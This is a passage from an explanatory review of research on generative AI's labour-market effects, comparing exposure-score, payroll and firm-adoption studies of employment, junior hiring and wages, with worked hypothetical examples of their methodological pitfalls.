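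Even a long ban on AI would not simply reverse the effect of introducing it. Suppose that a tool raises a worker's output from 100 to 120 over a year. If half of the gain comes from methods that the worker has learned and keeps, taking the tool away lowers output only to 110, a fall of 8 per cent. If the worker has instead forgotten how to do the job unaided, output may drop to 90, a fall of 25 per cent. There are signs of both effects. Wu cites evidence that customer service staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace during outages. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers increasingly refused to join METR's second trial because they did not want to work without AI. Fable 5's users had had the model for three days, too little time for either effect.

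Firms adapt to AI, as workers do. A company might adopt an AI agent, stop hiring graduates and two years later have 80 programmers instead of 100. If a ban then removed the agent, output would fall sharply, partly because the company no longer had the 20 programmers who would once have done the work and could not replace them in three weeks. The fall would therefore overstate how much the agent had added to production.

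## Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI

The bans and outages were too short to change anyone's job. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was a lasting change, but it reached employers everywhere at once, leaving no group without access. Kerr and Lincoln had the same problem with the national visa cap, so they compared cities that depended on the visa to different degrees. Economists now compare occupations in the same way. They use a score for how much of an occupation's work AI can do in place of a city's earlier dependence on visas, and the release of capable chatbots in place of the change in the cap.

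### How to score an occupation

Most studies use a score that Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published in 2024. They started from the US Department of Labor's lists of the tasks in each occupation. For every task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering the quality. A task counts fully if the model alone is enough, half if it would need extra software, and otherwise not at all. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three count fully and four count half, its score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.07 for construction jobs and 0.74 for jobs in computing and mathematics.

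Other scores record actual use. Anthropic publishes data on which of the same tasks people bring to its model Claude. In the first release, more than a third of the conversations concerned work in computing and mathematics, which employs 3.4 per cent of American workers. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, identifies the most exposed fifth of employment under each kind of score and finds that only about half of the workers in one group are also in the other. Ratings can include work that nobody yet gives to AI, and one company's usage records miss what people do with other companies' products. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) therefore repeats one employment comparison with ten versions of the score, drawn from different platforms.

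Usage scores can also respond to the labour market. If a firm that is losing customers tells its staff to use AI and then cuts jobs, usage will predict job losses that AI did not cause. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimated effect depends heavily on which score is used. It converts both scores to the same scale, the share of workers each would predict to be using AI. With the rated score, a ten-percentage-point increase in predicted use was associated with 2.7 per cent fewer job advertisements after ChatGPT's release, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. With Anthropic's score, the fall was 11 per cent and statistically significant.

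### From a score to an estimate

The simplest version of the method compares two groups of occupations in two periods. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) gives average hourly wages, in logarithms, for the most and least exposed quarters of employment.

| | Least exposed | Most exposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to October 2022 | 2.795 | 3.447 | 0.652 |
| November 2022 to June 2026 | 3.008 | 3.695 | 0.687 |
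| Change | 0.213 | 0.248 | 0.035 |

Wages rose about 3.5 per cent more in the most exposed occupations. Their share of employment also grew, from 24.1 to 24.5 per cent, while that of the least exposed fell from 25.9 to 24.9 per cent. These changes suggest that AI complements workers, but 71 per cent of workers in the most exposed group had a degree before ChatGPT, compared with 9 per cent in the least exposed. The 3.5 per cent difference therefore includes the effect of anything else that favoured graduates after 2022, as well as any widening of the wage gap that was already under way.

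Most researchers use the whole range of scores instead of two groups, and estimate

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after November 2022)

where β is the additional change in an occupation with a score of one, compared with an occupation that scores zero. As with the visa cap, β leaves out anything that AI did to all occupations alike.

The visa cap rose and later fell, so a researcher could check whether cities that relied on visa holders gained and then lost. ChatGPT's release was never reversed, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have followed the same path. Using the release date as the dividing line is also somewhat arbitrary. Frank and colleagues point out that language models were improving steadily before ChatGPT and have improved faster since, so its release changed public awareness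 more than the technology's abilities.

### Fewer recruits under 26

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by their rated exposure to AI.

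Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations ended up with 89 young workers for every 100 at the start, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 they would have employed had they kept pace with the rest. In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

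Experienced workers showed no such gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. This is evidence against a slump in demand for what those occupations produce, which should affect older workers too. But if firms stop recruiting for any reason, young people are affected first, since they are the ones looking for a first job.

Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Base pay grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

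Anthropic's data distinguish conversations in which Claude takes over a task from those in which it helps a person do it. In occupations where the first kind of use was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Occupations where the second kind was more common showed no such shortfall, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in them. If AI caused this pattern, it substitutes for young workers in some occupations and mildly complements older workers in others. The warning about usage scores also applies here.

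Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the pattern is weaker in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell only 2.2 per cent behind that in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, and the confidence interval includes zero. The gap in ADP's payroll data over the same years was 13.2 per cent. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so some of the young workers they did not hire may have gone to small firms outside the sample.

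Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar comparison with public data, subtracting the change among older workers from the change among the young. In employers' records by industry, young workers in exposed jobs fell about 16 per cent behind. In a household survey the gap was about 12 per cent, but only 2 per cent when every combination of occupation, state and month counted equally. They also applied the same exposure scores to the years around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and found gaps of 15 to 18 per cent. In those years the number of older workers in exposed jobs fell too, whereas this time it held up. Still, a gap of this size between young and old is not enough by itself to show that AI is the cause.

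### Lower pay without visible job losses

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, used the same rated score but found the reverse, with lower pay and no detectable change in employment. Their main data, from a government survey of employers, cover wages and job numbers for each occupation in each industry from 2018 to 2025. They kept only industries that rely on office and professional work, such as finance, information and business services. They compared occupations within the same industry and year, so a shock that hit all of banking, for example, cannot affect the result.

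Before 2022, wages in more and less exposed occupations moved together. By 2025, wages in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9 per cent relative to those at the 10th. The size of the effect depends on how the occupations are weighted. Azar and colleagues gave more weight to occupations whose exposure is unusual for their type, to make more and less exposed occupations easier to compare. Without that weighting, the average effect since ChatGPT shrinks from 4.6 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, though it remains statistically significant.

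The finding of "no detectable change" in employment is imprecise. Over the same range of exposure, the estimate is a fall of about 11 per cent, with an interval from a fall of about 28 per cent to a rise of about 10 per cent, so the data are compatible with large job losses as well as with none.

Azar and colleagues also used online CVs and job advertisements, collected by the data company Revelio and running to June 2026, to compare occupations within the same firm and year. Advertised wages were 8.7 per cent lower at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, and starting wages were 10.8 per cent lower, although Revelio estimates many starting wages with a model. Starting wages fell most in junior positions, including those held by people over 40. The yearly rate at which workers in exposed jobs moved to another employer also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of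 its earlier level. These workers did not become more likely to be out of work.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found falling pay in China too. Advertised wages fell by about 14 per cent after 2022 in neighbourhoods whose exposure in 2018 had been one standard deviation higher. But a shift-share version of the analysis failed its test for similar earlier trends, and Beijing's technology firms were under a regulatory crackdown at the time.

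### Why one study finds fewer jobs and the other lower pay

In labour demand theory, when demand for an occupation falls, employment drops if its workers can easily move to other jobs, and pay drops if they cannot. A 23-year-old can change careers more easily than a 45-year-old analyst whose skills few other jobs reward. We might therefore expect young workers to lose jobs and everyone else to lose pay. This fits part of the evidence, but not the finding that senior positions lost little.

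The two employment results are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a 19 per cent shortfall among them lowers an occupation's total employment by less than 2 per cent. The survey of employers doesn't record age, and its interval is far too wide to detect so small a change.

Fewer openings could also produce both results. If exposed occupations advertise fewer posts, fewer graduates can get in and fewer existing workers can move to a better offer, so employers have less reason to raise pay. Azar and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, workers in highly exposed jobs became less likely to leave a firm that paid poorly, which supports this account. The same effects would follow whatever caused the shortage of openings.

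Average pay can hide such a change. Suppose a firm pays 80 senior staff $100,000 each and 20 juniors $50,000 each, an average of $90,000. If ten juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 4.9 per cent to about $94,400, even though nobody got a raise. If the firm also cut everyone's pay by nearly 5 per cent, the average would still be about $90,000.

This may explain some of the figures in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article by Davis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Since late 2022, employment in computer systems design has fallen by 5 per cent, while average weekly wages have risen by 16.7 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally. Across 205 occupations, Davis found no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth. He then separated occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced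 workers earn more than beginners. Where experience brings no premium, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. Where the premium is among the highest, as for lawyers, the same increase was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. AI may be replacing what beginners learn from books and making experience more valuable, but the differences are small.

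The real conflict is over starting pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at new recruits and at people who stayed in their jobs, so a change in the mix of staff cannot explain their result. Pay grew slightly more slowly for stayers in exposed jobs, but young recruits' starting pay was not clearly related to exposure. Azar and colleagues found large falls in starting pay, but they studied only office-based industries and compared occupations within the same firm. Starting pay may have fallen for young recruits in those industries without showing up in the first study's economy-wide comparison, but nobody has yet run both comparisons on the same payroll records.

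### Programmers

Crane and Soto studied programmers, who are highly exposed on every score. They defined programmers, or "coders", by how important programming is to their occupation, a definition that covers about 3.7 per cent of American workers. The number of coders grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT, and growth slowed by 3.9 percentage points afterwards.

Part of that could reflect trouble in the industries where coders work. To remove this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if every industry had kept its earlier proportion of them. Suppose a software industry employs 400 coders and 600 other staff, and the other staff grow by 10 per cent. Coders would number 440 if they had kept pace, so if there are only 420, the shortfall of 20 is specific to the occupation. On this measure, coder employment has grown about 3 per cent a year more slowly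 since ChatGPT, a shortfall of roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto do not claim that AI destroyed these jobs, since many would-be coders found other work.

The calculation also removes part of any scale effect. If AI makes software cheaper and the industry therefore hires more salespeople, the expected number of coders rises too, and the measured shortfall grows. Crane and Soto's own test on bank tellers, for example, shows a large loss specific to tellers after cash machines arrived, although new branches kept the total number of tellers from falling.

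The same method found no slowdown among the least exposed fifth of jobs in most versions, as expected if AI were responsible. Other checks are less reassuring. About half of the estimates lose statistical significance when coders are defined more broadly or more narrowly. A test for sudden changes in the series found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, but the shortfall grew markedly only from mid-2024. Coders' average wages showed no break.

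### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues found in other data that the change began before ChatGPT's release. They used monthly claims for unemployment benefits to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups in each state. This risk is normally much lower in exposed occupations than in others, but the gap began to narrow in early 2022 and stopped narrowing soon after the release. They call the release "a faulty natural experiment".

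Benefit claims mostly record people who have lost a job, so this result is weak evidence on whether firms are hiring fewer graduates. The same paper has more direct evidence on that. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at a lower rate than earlier classes, and the gap opened months before ChatGPT was released. Something other than chatbots was therefore already reducing entry to exposed jobs in 2022, although AI could still have deepened the decline later. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that language models can handle found work faster after ChatGPT, and earned more in highly exposed jobs. If AI had made such knowledge worthless, the opposite should have happened.

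### Rival explanations

Several other things changed for office workers at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them by comparing only occupations that were similar in a given respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, at firms in the data since 2018. Standard errors are in brackets.

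| Occupational difference held constant | Employment gap |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9% (3.6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% (4.1) |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3% (4.0) |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2% (4.6) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1% (5.3) |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and graduates together | −8.0% (5.7) |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began to raise rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. When Frank and colleagues let unemployment risk in exposed occupations respond to both the interest rate and ChatGPT's release, the rate accounted for most of the change and the release added almost nothing. But rates rose just before the release and stayed high long afterwards, so a regression can hardly separate the two. The control in the table is also weak, because its measure of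 sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. Later events are more informative, because the gap for young workers kept widening until June 2026 even though rates had levelled off and then fallen.

**Hiring after the pandemic.** Technology firms and other employers of office workers recruited heavily during the pandemic and may simply have corrected the excess. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. A correction can explain the first 13 points of the fall, which had happened by about November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its level in 2018 and 2019. A correction might overshoot, but it would be odd for it to continue for more than three years.

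From 2022, American firms had to spread the tax deduction for research over several years instead of taking it at once. The rule covers software developers' salaries, so it made developers more expensive to employ. Crane and Soto's industry adjustment cannot remove this effect, because the rule affects developers more than their colleagues. But they also found the slowdown in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change should matter less. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and separately technology firms, the gap for young workers changed little. The tax change may have reduced the hiring of programmers, but it cannot explain why customer service has fewer young recruits.

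**Remote work.** Many exposed jobs can be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in online profiles and job advertisements that remote work accounts for much of the link between exposure and weaker junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as their payroll records allowed and still found a link with AI exposure. They also found the gap in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Removing the control for remote work barely changes Azar and colleagues' results. The fall in wages becomes somewhat larger in the survey of employers and slightly smaller in the Revelio data.

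**Education.** Only holding the share of graduates constant halves the gap. Doing so may remove the effect of something else that happened to graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. But it may also remove part of AI's effect, because chatbots are good at what people learn from textbooks. Holding firms' turnover constant caused the same problem in the European Central Bank's survey. The comparison is also limited, because graduates make up at most 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them. Where more than 70 per cent have degrees, young people's employment fell almost regardless of exposure.

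An exposure score does not measure whether an employer uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this when they grouped states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. However, states differ in many other ways, and the payroll records do not include firms' names, so the researchers could not check which firms had bought AI.

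## Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Some researchers have measured AI adoption directly, from firms' payments, surveys, job advertisements or software licences, instead of relying on occupations' exposure to AI. They face the same problem as visa researchers, because firms that choose an input differ from firms that do not. No lottery has allocated access to AI among employers, so each study needs another way to estimate what adopters would have done without it.

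Adopters may be firms that are expanding or firms that want to cut costs, so selection can bias the estimate in either direction. Among large adopters, expanding firms seem more common. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinationals that employ 38 per cent of American programmers. The early adopters of GitHub Copilot had hired more people each month before it went on sale to companies, and they had larger and more technical workforces. Hiring also fell at the multinationals that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 per cent of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024. A researcher who only compared adopters before and after adoption would mistake this general decline for an effect of AI.

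### What firms' payments show

Kharazian and colleagues used payment records from the expense-management company Ramp, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had paid AI suppliers at least $100 a month for three months in a row. Because adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI, the researchers compared each adopter with firms that adopted later, using only the months before those firms began. They analysed light and heavy spenders separately. Light spenders paid an average of $2.78 per employee per month and had no detectable change in staff numbers. Heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67, and their total staff grew by 10 per cent and their entry-level staff by 12 per cent.

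This growth is large relative to the firms' spending on AI. The average heavy spender had 27 employees with a mean salary of about $126,000, so 10 per cent growth meant nearly three more people and about $340,000 a year in pay. Its AI bill at the start was about $11,000 a year. AI could be worth many times its price, but another event, such as a new round of investment, would also explain why a young company buys AI and recruits at the same time. Venture capitalists had invested in 34 per cent of adopters and under 10 per cent of other firms. The later adopters are also an imperfect comparison group for heavy spenders, since staff numbers in the two groups already differed significantly in three of the 11 months tested before adoption.

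Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used the same kind of payment records to study one purchase, work bought through online freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. He took firms that had paid such platforms in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and sorted them into four groups by the share of their spending that went there. The design resembles the shift-share studies of the visa cap, with dependence on freelancers in place of dependence on visas. By the third quarter of 2025 the most dependent group had cut the freelance share of its spending by 15 percentage points more than the least dependent group, and had raised the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 points more. The ratio of the two changes is the estimate:

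extra AI spending per dollar of lost freelance spending = rise in AI share ÷ fall in freelance share

Stevens puts it at 3 cents, although the rounded figures give about 5. For the next most dependent group he found 30 cents, and he thinks the true figure is between the two. These estimates call for caution because they differ tenfold and because he picked the dependent firms by their spending in a single quarter. Some of those firms must have been paying for a one-off project, such as a new website, and would have stopped anyway. The most dependent group's freelance spending was already falling between late 2021 and early 2022. The figure for AI spending is also incomplete, because it leaves out Google, Microsoft and the pay of any engineers who set up the systems.

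Even an exact figure would measure replacement in only one kind of purchase, not the change in a firm's total demand for labour. Suppose a shop pays freelancers $10,000 a year to write product descriptions, then switches to AI for $300 and spends the other $9,700 on a part-time sales assistant. Stevens's ratio would be 3 cents per dollar, yet the shop's spending on labour would have fallen by only 3 per cent. If better descriptions brought in customers and the shop hired a second assistant, its demand for labour would have risen. This scale effect would appear in the payroll, which Stevens did not examine. He warns that his result is compatible with growing demand for labour overall, and the growth that Kharazian and colleagues found among heavy AI spenders could occur at the same firms that dropped their freelancers, though those freelancers would still have lost the work.

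### Two Danish studies

Denmark records every employee's pay each month, so researchers there can follow the staff of adopting firms without relying on online CVs. Two teams did so and reached different conclusions about employment.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, lawyers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Chatbot users earned about 9 per cent more than similar colleagues in the same occupation if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4 per cent more if it did not. But according to pay records, users had earned the same premium before ChatGPT appeared. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings and hours since November 2022 instead of levels, the effect was close to zero, and they could rule out effects above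 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

They then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not. Total hours, hiring and departures moved together in the two groups, and the data again rule out a difference in hours above 2 per cent. The share of young workers also changed similarly, with any difference no larger than a third of a percentage point. Because young workers make up about 8 per cent of employment, the data cannot rule out a loss of roughly 4 per cent of their jobs.

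The comparison is between firms with more AI use and firms with less, because many people use chatbots without being asked to. Where employers did nothing, 41 per cent of workers had tried chatbots at work and 7 per cent used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use, the figures were 76 and 18 per cent. Per 100 workers, encouragement added 35 users and 11 daily users. The data allow a loss of up to two jobs per 100 workers. If only daily use affects jobs, that is up to 2 ÷ 11, or almost a fifth of a job, for each additional daily user. The null result is therefore a much less precise estimate of the effect of use than of the effect of encouragement.

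*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, uses an official survey to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. The share of firms using AI rose from 15 per cent that year to 43 per cent in 2025, which left the remaining non-users an unusual comparison group. Adopters were also larger and had more educated staff from the outset. The paper therefore estimates each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, extends it forward, and measures how far the firm's employment departed from it. It then compares the departures of adopters with those of firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

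Employment at firms that adopted AI fell 6 per cent further below its trend than employment at non-adopters after two years, and 11 per cent further by late 2025. The whole gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which ended up about 15 per cent below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The small firms hired fewer people but did not dismiss more. Across all adopters, employment fell 25 per cent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 per cent below trend in others.

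| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Workers and workplaces in 11 exposed occupations | Firms |
| Adoption | The worker uses chatbots, or the employer encourages them | The firm first reports using AI in 2023 |
| Comparison | Non-users, or workplaces that do not encourage chatbots | Firms that report no AI use, each measured against its own 2021–22 trend |
| Data end in | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
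| Employment | No effect, with anything above 2% ruled out | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |
| Pay | No effect | No effect |

The extra year explains why the second study reports 11 per cent instead of 6, but even a gap of 6 per cent after two years conflicts with a limit of 2 per cent. The unit of analysis probably explains some of the remaining conflict. Small firms lost 15 per cent and large firms lost nothing, so an average of 11 per cent must give small firms most of the weight. If firms with over 100 staff employed 70 per cent of the workers, and each worker counted equally, the same losses would average about 4.5 per cent. A survey that samples workers by workplace may well give large employers more weight.

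Adoption also means different things. Firms that reported using AI in the official survey in 2023 were early adopters, whereas 43 per cent of employers encouraged chatbots in late 2024. The early adopters had more time to adjust and perhaps firmer plans to save on staff. Many people also used chatbots at workplaces that did not encourage them, which narrows any difference AI makes between the two kinds of workplace.

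The comparison with a firm's own past is the most doubtful step, because it assumes that growth in 2021 and 2022 would have continued. Suppose adopters grew by 8 per cent a year in that period and other firms by 4, and from 2023 both grew by 2 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to AI. After three years adopters would be about 16 per cent below their old trend and the others 6 per cent below theirs, a gap of 10 points. The gap would widen steadily, as it does in the Danish data. A boom year is also an especially poor guide to the trend of small firms, because their growth fluctuates most. These growth rates are invented and are not evidence about the Danish firms. The larger fall in exposed occupations fits an effect of AI better, but small firms may also have overhired mainly in those occupations after the pandemic. Bonin and colleagues do not claim to have found a causal effect. They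 think firms probably decide about AI and staff together, as parts of one strategy.

The two studies do not conflict on pay or dismissals. By the end of 2025, AI had not lowered the wages of people in work at Danish employers, and firms that needed fewer staff left posts empty instead of dismissing people.

### Juniors and seniors in the same firm

One way to allow for differences in firms' prospects is to compare workers within the same firm. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online CVs to compare junior with senior staff inside each of about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a generative AI "integrator", someone hired to build the technology into the firm's work. They used a language model to find these advertisements among those that mentioned generative AI. By March 2025, 10,433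 firms had posted at least one. These firms were 3.7 per cent of the sample and employed 16 per cent of its workers.

Suppose an adopter's junior staff shrinks by 4 per cent while its senior staff grows by 8 per cent, and at other firms juniors grow by 3 per cent and seniors by 6 per cent. Juniors fall behind seniors by 12 points at the adopter and by 3 points elsewhere, so adoption is associated with a relative loss of 9 points for juniors. A lost customer or new investor that affects juniors and seniors equally cannot produce this result. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a relative loss of about 9 per cent six quarters after the start of 2023, and the gap between juniors and seniors had been fairly stable in the years before.

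The same 9 points would result if adopters had kept their juniors growing at 3 per cent and expanded their senior staff by 15. The authors therefore also compared juniors at adopting firms with juniors elsewhere, and again found a fall of about 9 per cent. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. These results suggest that juniors also lost ground in absolute terms, although the second comparison, unlike the first, does not control for shocks that hit a whole firm. Adopters reduced their junior staff by hiring fewer juniors. Fewer juniors left than before, and slightly more were promoted.

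The study counts a firm as an adopter only if it advertised for an integrator, which is a strict test. Far more than 3.7 per cent of American firms use AI, so most users must be in the comparison group, which makes the measured effect too small. But a firm that recruits someone to rebuild its work around AI has gone further than one that lets its staff use a chatbot, which may be why juniors lost jobs in this study and not in the survey of Danish workplaces. After 2023, adopters also became less likely to include tasks that AI can do in their advertisements for junior jobs, but their advertisements for senior jobs showed no similar change.

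The start-ups in the Ramp records do not fit this pattern. Those that spent heavily on AI raised the entry-level share of their staff by about 1.1 percentage points. Firms with 27 people and new funding may hire beginners for almost any work. An established company that regularly hires graduates has more junior posts to leave unfilled.

### Adoption that somebody else decides

Comparisons within a firm cannot remove a shock that affects juniors more than seniors, and such a shock may lead a firm to adopt AI. A better comparison would use firms that adopted it for reasons unrelated to their own staffing. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, looked for such firms among the foreign affiliates of multinationals in 41 countries. They also inferred adoption from job advertisements. Their data included 1.25 billion advertisements and 154 million employment records.

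When a multinational adopts AI, its Brazilian affiliate is likely to adopt it too, regardless of business conditions in Brazil. The parent's adoption therefore acts as an outside push, much like a lottery win. The researchers compared affiliates of multinationals that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of those that had not. As in a lottery, dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in adoption rates gives the effect on affiliates that adopt because of the push.

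Affiliates of adopters ended up with a smaller share of junior staff, mainly because they employed more seniors. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment rose by 6.7 per cent, junior employment fell by 3 per cent and the junior share fell by 1.9 percentage points. If juniors had been 30 of every 100 staff, there would now be 29.1 juniors and 74.7 seniors, and the junior share would be 28 per cent. The growth in seniors alone would account for about two-thirds of that fall. Total staff would have risen by almost 4 per cent, in line with the paper's cautious finding of modest growth. In the terms used in studies of immigration, AI at these firms looks like a complement to senior workers and perhaps a weak substitute for juniors.

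The method assumes that the parent's adoption affects the affiliate's staff only by leading the affiliate to adopt, and that the parent did not adopt because of something that would have changed the affiliate's staff anyway. Several ordinary events would break this assumption:

- A parent whose products sell well worldwide may buy AI and expand abroad at the same time. That would exaggerate the growth in total staff, though it would not lower the junior share unless expansion favours seniors.
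- A parent that reorganises the whole group may adopt AI and also move entry-level work to one cheap location. Juniors would disappear from the other affiliates because of the move.
- Headquarters may use AI to do reports that juniors in Brazil used to write. The Brazilian office loses the posts without adopting anything, and dividing by its own adoption overstates what adoption does.

The measure of adoption is also biased toward counting growing companies as adopters, because they place more advertisements and so have more chances to mention AI in one of them.

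Raymond and Dillon used the timing of firms' contract reviews with GitHub, which is harder to connect with a firm's plans. All their firms already stored their code with GitHub under a corporate contract, which they reviewed on a regular schedule. Buying new software in a large company requires lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers, and the review brought them together anyway. A firm whose review fell soon after Copilot's launch in January 2023 could therefore add it easily, while a firm whose review came later would have had to start a separate process. The schedules were set before Copilot existed, so they should have nothing to do with how many programmers a firm wanted in 2023.

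A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and its monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6 per cent lower. Among the firms that adopted because of the review, the implied fall in quarterly hiring is 29 per cent. (Dividing 7.6 by 0.20 would give 38 per cent, but the two estimates cover different intervals.) A typical firm had hired 55 technical workers a quarter, so it would hire about 16 fewer. The average firm had 8,000 employees, and neither departures nor the total number of technical staff changed visibly within the year, so a study of headcount alone would have missed the fall in hiring.

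The fall was almost entirely in junior jobs that consist mostly of writing code. Firms that adopted because of the review hired about 40 per cent fewer junior software engineers and as many experienced ones as before. They became more selective about experienced engineers, and those they hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and more often held a master's degree or doctorate. The trials of Copilot had found the largest productivity gains among beginners, but higher output per beginner evidently did not lead these firms to want more beginners, which is consistent with the theory of labour demand.

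Two checks support the design. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, so the reviews themselves do not seem to trigger cuts. Reviews after the launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff. The remaining risk is that firms bought other new GitHub products at the same review. This would matter only if those products replaced junior programmers, which seems unlikely. The result applies to large companies that already had many programmers and would otherwise have put off buying Copilot. The study period ended in June 2025, before companies used agents widely, so the result concerns a tool that mostly completed lines of code and answered questions.

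These results help explain why earlier studies disagree. Raymond and Dillon estimate that a general slump in technical jobs accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Comparisons between occupations can overestimate the number of jobs lost to AI by including losses from that slump, while comparisons between adopters and other firms can underestimate it.

### Hiring cuts that come before adoption

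Employers can react to a technology before they have it, which economists call anticipation. Training a graduate takes a year or more, so a firm that expects AI to do graduates' work in 2026 may stop recruiting them in 2024. The law firms that left a post empty because they expected to get the tool soon did something similar. Anticipation also distorts the baseline against which researchers measure change.

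Three hypothetical firms each have 100 staff at the end of 2022. One adopts AI in January 2025, another expects to adopt it in 2027, and the third neither uses AI nor expects to.

| Staff at the end of | Adopts in 2025 | Expects to adopt in 2027 | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2024 | 94 | 97 | 100 |
| 2025 | 92 | 96 | 100 |

AI has cost the adopter eight jobs. A researcher who uses the month before adoption as the baseline and compares the adopter with the unaffected firm finds a loss of two. Comparing the adopter with the firm that will adopt later lowers the estimate to one, because that firm also cut a job during 2025. Moving the baseline back to 2022 corrects only part of the error in this second comparison, because the adopter has lost eight jobs since then and the later adopter four, which gives an estimate of four.

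Anticipation also makes the usual check for selection unreliable. Researchers look for differences in growth before adoption, and treat a decline as a sign that adopters were in trouble for other reasons. In the table, the adopter loses six jobs before it adopts, all of them because of AI. A researcher who mistook this for an existing trend and projected it forward would expect the firm to lose about three more jobs in 2025. It loses only two, so AI would seem to have saved one job.

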